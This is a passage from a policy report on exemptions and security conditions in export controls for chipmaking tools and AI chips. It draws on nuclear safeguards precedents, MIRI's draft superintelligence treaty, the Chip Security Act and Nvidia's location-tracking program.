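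If the bill became law in this form, allies would have 240 days to adopt similar controls, and the Commerce Department could extend that deadline once by up to 60 days. The United States would then apply its own rules to equipment from countries that had not complied. The bill's original deadline was 150 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The controls would expire after five years.

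The final wording may differ from the April text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised language in November. Eastland wrote on 4 December that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools but would no longer face an outright ban. That may be the change already visible in April. Under a permission requirement, officials could approve security patches by category, but without an express exemption the supplier would have to ask for approval.

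The Dutch government opposes the bill. IO+, citing Politico, reports that the government prefers case-by-case licensing and regards the bill's reach beyond US borders as unacceptable. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. An exemption for security patches alone would hardly reduce that loss, since most of that revenue presumably comes from ordinary maintenance and parts.

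There is also a security argument for letting ASML's engineers continue to visit. A pseudonymous lithography veteran told the Hindustan Times that a servicing ban would probably give the machines to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect the data in them. The American Enterprise Institute replies in effect that it is more dangerous for ASML to keep several hundred machines running indefinitely. For an advanced Chinese fab, the Institute probably has the stronger argument, since maintenance helps the fab make restricted chips now, while copying the machines might take years to produce results. The choice is less clear for a patch that only closes a security hole. Withholding it does little to slow the fab, and supplying it does little to help the exporting country unless the hole also exposes the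 supplier's secrets or an auditor's records.

### SEMI's security standards

A drafter who wanted to exempt security work on chipmaking machines could base the definition on two standards from SEMI, the industry's trade association. SEMI E187, from 2022, sets minimum security requirements for new fab equipment, covering operating systems that still receive updates, safe network connections, protection against malware, and logs of security events. SEMI E188 covers malware that arrives with a machine or a service engineer, and calls for suppliers to scan equipment before they hand it over.

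Taiwanese chipmakers had a large part in developing E187 after the 2018 malware outbreak at TSMC. A foundry can write both standards into its purchase contracts, so that the supplier has to show that each machine complies. The resulting scan reports and event logs also help an auditor judge whether a machine's data can be trusted. If malware changes the number of wafers that an etching machine reports, the audit log will contain the wrong number even if nobody can tamper with the log itself.

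A machine that met E187 on delivery needs continuing updates to stay secure, but under the April text of the MATCH Act, each update at a covered Chinese fab would need a licence. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate in the Hindustan Times, more than double the number at the end of 2023, so over half of them arrived after SEMI published E187.

Compliance with a SEMI standard would still be a poor test for an export exemption on its own. The standards cover how secure a machine is, regardless of what it makes. Malware protection, for example, doesn't reduce the number of defects an inspection machine can find. And since E187 applies to whole machines, an exemption for "E187-compliant equipment" would cover an entire lithography machine as well as its firewall. It would be safer to use the standards to help define the work covered by a servicing exemption, such as a malware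 scan or an operating-system patch, and to require separately that the work not change the machine's speed, resolution or alignment.

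## Inspection equipment under nuclear controls and proposed AI treaties

Nuclear law, unlike a technical standard such as SEMI E187, exempts equipment mainly because of who uses it and who keeps control of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, known as safeguards, to make sure that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors bring cameras, seals and radiation detectors into plants around the world. Some of this equipment comes from the United States, which therefore had to decide how the IAEA could take it to countries that American exporters could not freely supply.

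### An exemption for the inspector

The main US rule is a licence exception called GOV, in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It lets exporters send goods and software for official safeguards use to the IAEA in Vienna, its field offices in Toronto and Tokyo, and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate in Luxembourg. The IAEA may then take the equipment to any country, as long as it keeps control of the equipment or otherwise safeguards it, and returns it to Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo when it is obsolete or no longer needed.

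The exception depends on who uses an instrument and for what purpose, and does not list cameras or seals. An instrument that qualifies when the IAEA uses it for safeguards would not qualify if a plant's own engineers bought it. If AI chip controls took the same approach, whether a wafer inspection machine qualified would depend only on whether the inspectors kept control of it, and no one would have to decide whether such machines are protective in general.

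Keeping inspection equipment from helping the operator would be harder in a chip factory than in a nuclear plant. A sealed camera can stay in a nuclear plant for years without helping anyone run the reactor. But a chip factory could raise its yield just by seeing an inspection machine's results, so the inspectors would have to control the results as well as the machine.

GOV also limits what the IAEA can receive. It excludes items on the EAR's Very Sensitive List, and those on the Sensitive List may go only to a group of close US partners. It also excludes the more strictly controlled encryption items, so a camera that encrypts its pictures may need the encryption exception instead. BIS bars all licence exceptions for devices "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications, unless they go to a US government agency. That restriction would rule out a listening device disguised as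 a seal, though perhaps not a genuine camera with a hidden microphone.

The EAR restrict exports for certain nuclear activities even when those activities are under safeguards, but a sentence in GOV exempts the monitoring functions of the IAEA and Euratom from that restriction. A similar sentence would be especially useful for AI chips. Section 744.23 has no such exemption for people who monitor advanced fabs, and no licence exception can override its control on those fabs. A drafter would therefore need to add an exemption to section 744.23 as well as an exception for the equipment.

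The GOV exception is broader for chemical weapons inspectors than for the IAEA. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can receive goods and software on similar terms, along with the know-how to maintain, repair and operate them. The exception also covers what its inspectors learn by looking at American equipment during a visit. For the IAEA, it covers only goods and software, so handing over design documents would need some other authorisation.

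Inspectors also take material away for analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 110.11 Export of IAEA safeguards samples* exempts these samples from the usual nuclear export licence, up to a combined 100 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 per facility per year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so exporting that much from one facility would take at least 80 years. A similar cap would suit an auditor sending a few finished chips to a foreign laboratory for examination, because so few chips add very little computing power.

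### Help with reactor safety

An American engineer can help a foreign reactor by giving advice as well as by supplying equipment. The US Department of Energy controls such advice under a separate set of rules, Part 810. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* distinguishes activities that need "specific authorization" from those that are "generally authorized" and need no further permission under Part 810.

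Two of the general authorisations concern safety at foreign plants. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* allows an American to help prevent or correct a radiological emergency at a safeguarded plant after notifying the department in writing, if the department does not object within 48 hours. The emergency must pose a significant danger to people outside the plant, and the department must judge that there is no other way to deal with it.

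Ordinary safety advice to an existing civilian reactor has a slower procedure than emergency work, which can go ahead if the department does not reply. The reactor must be under safeguards, and the applicant must name the safety standards that the advice will address. The department must then approve the work in writing within 45 days, so despite its name, this authorisation works much like a licence with a deadline.

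Neither route can be used for sensitive nuclear technology, such as know-how for enriching uranium. The same section also authorises work by full-time IAEA employees, as well as activities under the 1980 agreement that lets the IAEA apply safeguards in the United States.

The 48-hour procedure would suit the security firm that wants to help a hacked fab in China, because the firm might otherwise wait about two months for a licence. The government would still see each case before the work began. But this offers no protection if officials do not have time to read the notices before the short deadline. An off-site radiation danger is also easier to recognise than a break-in serious enough to justify the fast route.

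### How inspectors and hosts check a device

An exemption can let inspectors ship a camera to a plant, but they still need to know that the plant's operator has not altered it. For decades the IAEA has used a metal seal made of two small caps that lock over the ends of a wire. Inspectors photograph random marks inside the seal before using it, then compare the marks with the photograph when they remove it. An operator who cut the wire and fitted a new seal would have to reproduce the marks exactly.

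Other seals use a loop of optical fibres. In one type, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random when the inspector closes the seal, leaving a pattern of light and dark points that the inspector photographs. An electronic version sends light through the loop and records the time whenever someone opens it.

Surveillance cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering and cryptographically sign their pictures, much as an AI chip signs an attestation report. The signature shows that a picture hasn't been edited, but not that the camera is pointing at the right door, so inspectors also use seals and visit in person.

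The host has the opposite worry, that the camera records more than it should. One solution is to let the host take copies apart. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical cameras. The host chooses three at random to dismantle and one of the other seven to install. If the inspectors have secretly altered b of the ten, the chance that the host finds none of them and then installs one is:

P = [C(10 − b, 3) / C(10, 3)] × b / 7

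C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three cameras from n. With one altered camera, P is 10%. With two, P reaches its maximum of 13%, but the host would find at least one altered camera 53% of the time. Most inspectorates would probably not take that risk. Inspectors have to watch the installed camera from the moment the host chooses it, because the host could alter it too.

This method is hard to reconcile with the GOV exception, which requires the IAEA to keep control of its equipment. The IAEA hardly controls three cameras that a host has dismantled, and dismantling them may reveal know-how that the exception does not cover. An exemption for chip auditors should therefore say whether the host may dismantle samples.

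The host also needs to check the data that the equipment sends out. If a camera encrypts its pictures, the host cannot see what is leaving the plant. If it sends them unencrypted with a signature, the host can read them, but the signature may carry a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed this in the late 1970s while studying ways to verify limits on missiles. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, so a device can send secret information by choosing among them. Ten hidden bits could identify one missile silo out of 1,000, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values. A method that allows only one valid signature for each message removes this choice.

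When a measurement would reveal a secret, designers can hide the details and show only the conclusion. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure plutonium from weapons and display only whether it met agreed conditions, with an "information barrier" holding back the rest of the data. An inspection machine in a fab could likewise tell an auditor whether the features on a wafer are finer than the fab has declared, without showing anyone where the defects are. The fab's engineers would then learn little that could help them raise yield.

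### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Some governments hesitate to share even tools designed solely to prevent misuse. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. After the September 2001 attacks, US officials feared that terrorists or rogue officers might seize one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and they debated whether to offer Pakistan the technology.

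David Sanger and William Broad described the debate over sharing nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan in the *New York Times* in November 2007. Many government experts wanted to share the locks because they thought Pakistan's weapons were especially vulnerable. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued that the United States should help any country with nuclear weapons to prevent their unauthorised use. On this view, securing a foreign arsenal makes everyone safer, including the country that supplies the locks.

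Opponents feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. A good lock sits deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot bypass it, and explaining how to fit one may reveal parts of the weapon's design. The same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also posed a legal problem, because it forbids the United States to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it did not test a weapon before 1967. It is debatable whether a lock helps a country acquire a weapon it already has, but the treaty has no exception for security devices that would settle the question.

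Pakistan also had doubts, because an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapon. The United States gave Pakistan other help, such as equipment to protect its nuclear sites, but not the locks.

A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may also keep more of them assembled or send them to more bases, which could make a war more dangerous even though the locks make theft harder. Strong security on an AI chip raises a milder version of this concern, because the chip's owner may feel able to use it for more sensitive work. Exporting some of the security circuits inside a processor might also reveal how to make chips, while exporting a seal for a crate of chips would not.

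### Fuel for Tarapur

The clearest warning about safety exemptions comes from two reactors at Tarapur, on India's west coast. American companies built them in the 1960s, and the United States supplied their fuel until it changed its policy after India's 1974 nuclear test. France and then China took over. By 2000 India needed a new supplier, and Russia was willing to provide the fuel.

Russia belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries that agree on guidelines for nuclear trade. Under the guidelines in force since 1992, members were not to supply countries such as India that did not accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The one exception was for transfers "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities", which members could authorise "only in exceptional cases" and "if safeguards are applied to those facilities".

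Russia invoked this exception and shipped about 58 tonnes of uranium fuel to Tarapur in 2001. According to the US State Department, 32 of the group's 34 members had voiced strong concerns at a December 2000 meeting and regarded the shipment as inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The United States called on Russia to cancel the deal. Russia replied that the reactors were under safeguards and needed the fuel to run safely.

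The critics had the better argument. A reactor that runs out of fresh fuel produces less power and eventually shuts down. It still needs cooling, but fresh fuel doesn't cool it. The fuel was therefore essential for the reactors' operation, but not for their *safe* operation. If the exception covered everything a plant needs to keep running, it would cover almost any export to an existing plant.

Russia's reading had some basis, however. The text does not say that the plant must be in danger, and an operator short of fuel may run old fuel for longer than is wise. The guidelines also left the judgment to the supplier. Members were supposed to inform and, where appropriate, consult one another, but they did not need anyone's agreement. Because the guidelines are not a treaty, the other members could protest but had no legal means of stopping the shipment.

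In 2006 Russia used the exception again, for about 60 tonnes. The United States objected more mildly this time. President Bush had just agreed on civil nuclear cooperation with India, and the State Department complained mainly about the timing, because India had not yet taken the steps it had promised in return. In 2008 the group waived its general rule for India, which largely removed the need for the exception.

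A similar exception for chip factories would be easy to abuse. Fabs use toxic and flammable gases, so a gas detector is plainly a safety device. But a supplier could describe a replacement valve, a maintenance visit or a software upgrade as essential for safe operation, and each would help the fab make more chips. The US reactor rule is more careful than the guidelines were, because applicants must name the safety standard at issue and the Department of Energy decides whether the help may go ahead.

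### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Proposed AI treaties face the same choices without decades of practice to draw on. The most detailed example is the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. No government is negotiating the draft. MIRI's *Summary* presents it as an example of what an agreement could contain, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

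Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs. Members would gather almost all AI chips into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory onwards. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

The agreement would depend heavily on protective tools. Article V requires a register of chips with their serial numbers where available, and the Technical Body may ask for custody records when chips move. Article VII lists ways to monitor how the chips are used, including inspectors, "tamper-proof cameras", power measurements and security mechanisms on the chips. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, which has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in use.

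The draft also restricts the movement of chipmaking equipment, which it defines as "equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips". The definition lists metrology and test machines alongside lithography and etching machines. The draft therefore treats testing as part of a fab's capability, as the April text of the MATCH Act does.

Article VI makes this equipment harder to transfer than AI chips. Chip transfers between members have a presumption of approval, but equipment transfers do not. Each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider whether the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Transfers of either chips or equipment to countries outside the coalition have a presumption of denial.

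Scher and colleagues explain the difference by how long the goods last. AI chips are typically useful for a few years, but a factory can produce them for much longer. A country might join, build up its chip industry with other members' equipment and then withdraw. That risk is a good reason to restrict an inspection machine that raises yield, but not to delay a device that only counts wafers.

The equipment rule also applies to transfers "within" a member. Read literally, it would bar an American toolmaker from selling an inspection machine to an American fab for its AI chip line unless China agreed, and it would let the United States block the same kind of sale inside China. This may be unintended, but the text has no exception for domestic sales.

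### The search for an exemption in the draft

Articles V to VII contain no general exemption for monitoring tools, and neither does the rest of the draft. A few clauses come close.

Article IV lets the Technical Body create "carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These carveouts apply to AI training, so they might allow a developer to do a larger training run but would not allow an inspector to import a machine.

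Under Article V, members normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, but in an emergency they may move chips "for safety or security reasons" and notify the Technical Body and the Council as soon as practicable. The Technical Body then checks that the transfer took place as reported. This is an express security exemption, but it covers chips rather than the tools that protect them. It shares a weakness with the Tarapur exception. The draft does not define a security reason, so the member moving the chips would decide at first whether it had one. The Technical Body would later confirm that the chips had arrived, but it might not learn whether there had been an emergency.

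Article VII requires the Technical Body to develop better ways of monitoring chips and requires members to support this work. However, Article VIII restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips", which might include a better wafer inspection machine. Developing such a machine for inspectors could therefore fall under both articles, and the Technical Body's research division would have to decide which applied.

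The proposed treaty could allow an exemption. The Technical Body can propose changes to technical definitions, subject to a veto by either Council member, so it could remove specified inspection tools from the definition of chipmaking equipment. The Council could also delegate approval of such tools to the Technical Body. Neither step appears to require an amendment, as long as it does not change the equipment rule's basic purpose.

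### A camera, a seal and an inspection machine

The draft's definitions lead to different results for three typical tools:

| Tool | Does the draft treat it as equipment for making AI chips? | Transfer between members | Transfer to a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance camera | No, unless it is part of a production machine | Generally free | May need authorisation if it contains a modern chip |
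| Simple tamper-evident seal | No | Free | Free |
| Wafer inspection machine for an AI chip line | Yes | Needs US and Chinese agreement | Presumption of denial |

Many modern cameras contain a small processor for recognising images, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes specialised AI processors of every size. If transferring a product counts as transferring the chip inside it, the Technical Body would have to authorise and track these cameras, though approval would be presumed between members. For non-members, the draft also restricts ordinary chips made on processes of 28 nanometres or better. An annex could exempt chips inside monitoring devices, but the draft leaves the details of its chip definition for later.

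A simple seal raises no such problem. A custody record that only listed who held each chip would not count as equipment either, but software that also controlled a testing machine might count.

The definition names metrology, so it covers the inspection machine, and the text makes no exception for machines that belong to inspectors. The same machine might be unrestricted on a different production line, because Article VI allows members to trade equipment for other advanced chips freely, and many inspection machines can examine both phone and AI processors. A fab could buy one for phone processors and later use it for AI chips. Monitors would have to notice the switch, perhaps by comparing the machine's records with the fab's output.

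The consensus rule could stop production as well as inspection. Article VI halts AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not "feasible or implemented". If a Chinese fab's monitoring plan required a foreign inspection machine and the United States withheld its agreement, the fab could not carry out the plan and would have to stop making AI chips. China could do the same to an American fab. The two countries would therefore have good reason to agree on a list of inspection equipment before the rule took effect.

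If the monitors only needed to know how advanced the fab's process was, they could avoid this problem by sending a few finished processors to a laboratory in another member country. Exporting the processors would carry a presumption of approval, after the usual notice.

National export law is a separate obstacle. The draft requires members to carry out its "verification arrangements" but does not suspend their own licensing rules. An American wafer counter for an advanced Chinese fab could satisfy the agreement and still need a licence under § 744.23. Licence exception GOV would not apply, because its safeguards paragraph covers the IAEA and Euratom but not a new AI inspectorate. Unless the United States amended its own rules when it joined, its officials could delay inspections it had agreed to.

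### The earlier book version

MIRI's draft is easy to confuse with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts define chipmaking equipment in the same words, including metrology and test machines, and neither extends its presumption of approval to equipment transfers. The supplement's notes give the same reason as MIRI's draft, that a country might build a chip industry and then leave the treaty.

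The two versions differ in who decides whether equipment can be transferred. In the book version, a new International Superintelligence Agency would authorise transfers after assessing the risk of diversion or withdrawal. Its Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would take most decisions by majority. No single country could automatically block the transfer of an inspection machine, whereas either the United States or China could under the November 2025 draft.

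In the book version, an international agency would monitor chips itself, as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. In the later November draft, the Technical Body mostly coordinates inspections by the members, and the United States and China each run their own verification effort as well. A Chinese data centre might therefore have to accept an American camera rather than one from an international agency, which would make it more important for the host to be able to take copies of the camera apart.

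### A treaty clause for inspectors' equipment

The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows "no restriction by the inspected State Party" on inspectors bringing the approved equipment they need onto a site. Neither draft has such a clause. The OPCW's staff prepare the list of approved equipment, and the member states approve it.

The host may examine the equipment when the inspectors arrive, to confirm that each item matches its approved description and carries the OPCW's authentication. It can refuse an item that does not match, but it cannot refuse an approved one merely because it does not want it on the site. This clause covers entry into the host country, while GOV covers exports from the United States. Inspectors need both, because either government could otherwise hold up the equipment.

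MIRI's drafters modelled their surprise inspections on the convention's but did not copy this clause. Their draft would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, but it has no rule on what the inspectors may bring. The Council could approve their equipment together with the inspection, but the two countries would then be negotiating over cameras and test machines while the suspected country had time to move its chips.

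An approved list would clear cameras, seals and wafer counters for export in advance. It could also include a wafer inspection machine if the inspectors operated the machine themselves, withheld the detailed results from the fab and took it away afterwards.

Arms control treaties have sometimes required a country to supply equipment, not just allowed it to. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared most of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues note that each side also had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to interpret the recordings. An AI agreement could similarly require a chip designer's government to provide the software that reads attestation reports from that designer's chips. That government would then no longer be free to refuse to export the software.

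## Easier licensing for AI chips with built-in security features

A regulator could also ease the limits on the controlled chip itself. If an exporter can prove that a restricted processor is still in Malaysia, BIS has less reason to fear that it has gone to China, and could allow larger shipments or stop requiring an individual licence. But an AI chip, unlike a seal or a wafer counter, gives its holder a lot of computing power, so the exporting country would be harmed much more if the security feature failed.

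### Conditional export controls

Tao Burga's proposal for rebuilding.tech would have BIS state the security properties it wants and leave chip companies to work out how to provide them. Chips with those properties would face fewer limits than equally fast chips without them, which would give the companies a commercial reason to build the features.

Burga proposed applying the idea through a licence exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP). It let a company in a middle tier of countries receive up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. There was no limit per country, so a smuggler who wanted more could set up another shell company for a few thousand dollars. Burga would lower the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keep it at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified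 as "High Security". A smuggler who wanted 2,400 uncertified chips, as in the Malaysian case CNAS describes, would then need 12 shell companies instead of two.

Under Burga's draft rule, a chip model could qualify for the certificate if the exporter and BIS could easily check, for example monthly, that the chips had not moved to a forbidden destination. It could also qualify if the chips became much less useful for forbidden work, for instance because an operating licence lapsed or the links between chips slowed down. Either way, the feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it. Defeating it should also take time or money for each chip, so that a person could not defeat it on thousands of chips by breaking just one.

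The chip company would have to prove all this, because BIS lacks the staff and expertise to do its own testing. Exporters would report any successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

BIS has made similar bargains before. In 2016 it exempted transfers of sensitive data from the usual export restrictions if the sender encrypted the data to a strict standard, and the large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet it. In January 2025 BIS offered foreign data centres easier access to chips if they could show the chips had not left the country, and it named measuring signal delay as one possible way to check their location.

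Burga argues that his plan carries little risk because it only tightens the rules for less secure chips. If someone defeated the security features, buyers would get no more than the 1,700 chips they could already get. That was true under the rules he wanted to amend. But LPP was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS no longer enforces, and exporters now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore. A new quota for certified chips would loosen that requirement, so defeating the security features would cause harm.

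Burga prefers an incentive to a requirement because many of the features need years of research, and a premature requirement could force companies to install something that doesn't work. He makes an exception for location checks, which rely on functions that advanced chips already have.

### Location from signal delay

A location check works much like attestation, with a stopwatch added. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

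d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre.

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance at the speed of light | Farthest possible distance through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
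| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

The fibre figures are reliable only if the signal travelled through fibre. A smuggler could use a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector would use the larger distance.

The server's location affects what the result proves. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, and Burga expects the method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles.

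Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Network congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all lengthen the round trip, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the chip is within 900 km. But the server can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

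Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a relay computer in Malaysia to respond in its place. The relay cannot sign the random number it receives, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip's reply. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so the round trip adds about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, which is too slow to pass a 10-millisecond test.

If the smuggler has also copied the chip's secret key, the relay can sign the number itself and pass the test while the chip works in China, because the check locates only whatever holds the key. As with attestation, the greatest danger is a firmware flaw that exposes the keys of a whole product line. The server needs protection too, since anyone who controls it can report any delay they like.

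Unplugging the chip is a much easier way to avoid the check. Burga accepts this and argues that BIS could use missing replies to decide where to investigate. But if 1% of 100,000 chips missed a monthly check for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a month, and it made only about 150 end-use checks a month in fiscal year 2025. For most missing replies, BIS would have to rely on exporters' explanations instead of sending an official.

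### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require security checks for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three chip bills bound for the defence act had undergone "minimal changes".

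The version of 28 June, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill, is therefore probably a good guide to the final wording. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers AI chips for data centres and products that contain them, including the encryption products in the ".z" entries. It accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

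- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce trusts
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chips have not gone to a country of concern.

The bill calls the statements "attestations", as the foundry rule does. A US company can use them only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Of the three methods the bill describes in detail, only the location check uses a function of the chip itself, so a chip with no new security features could still comply.

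Commerce would have to meet these deadlines:

| Deadline | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days after enactment | Publish draft regulations |
| One year after enactment | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered exports |
| Two years after enactment, then yearly for three years | Assess whether better mechanisms are needed |
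| Up to two years after an assessment | Require better mechanisms if it chooses |

If the bill became law this month, the basic requirement might therefore not take effect until December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the May 2025 version set the basic requirement's deadline at 180 days, and that better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to "periodic" audits, because a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

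Recent smuggling cases give that criticism some support. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes one in which defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. Surprise visits would make such staging harder, and requiring a signed reply from each chip would make it harder still, because a dummy server has no key to sign with.

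The duty to report suspicious cases became weaker during drafting. Under the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including cases of tampering. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty. Both versions give exporters reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before a report is due.

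Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips to supply the necessary information. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it under a future AI treaty.

Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

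The June text contains no licensing relief. Commerce's reports to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible controls on chips with security mechanisms, but BIS does not have to adopt them. A July 2025 draft posted by the House Rules Committee stated that better detection of smuggling could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects BIS to deny more licences under the March version. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. A chip company would therefore have to meet the new security condition without getting easier access to foreign markets, unless BIS or Congress later added the relief that Burga proposes.

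### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its treatment of certain chips for China based on the chips' speed and the parties' promises, not on built-in security. Only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify for case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits.

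The exporter must certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that the Chinese order will not delay American ones. It must also certify that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

Other conditions concern security. The buyer must vet its own customers and keep banned users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the physical security at the site and name any intended remote users in countries of concern. These safeguards depend heavily on the Chinese buyer's honesty, and BIS has no technical way to check most of them remotely.

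An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before each shipment. The laboratory may not have financial ties to the exporter or the buyer, and no company from China or another embargoed country may own a stake in it. It checks that the chips perform as the licence application states and stay below the limits. This testing would catch an exporter who tried to ship faster chips under a false label, but it cannot show what happens to the chips after they arrive.

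Maxwell Roberts, of the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticised the rule, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Roberts argued that BIS would struggle to verify how a competitor used the chips or where they went, so the sales could speed up China's military modernisation despite the conditions.

BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report, citing licensing records that a House committee chair released in November. Tencent had approval to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. A *New York Times* investigation found that some other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

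None of these chips had shipped by May. In August, Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to The Standard, and in November it announced that it had stopped selling H200s to China under the licences. It probably shipped few, if any, so the rule has provided little evidence of whether its security conditions work.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence program in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It estimates the chips' locations from network delays and data the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The program was optional at first.

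On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the free program. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the change particularly affects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. A week earlier, Commerce had put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on the Entity List. Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China.

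The program lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a cloud company that refuses the program or switches it off.

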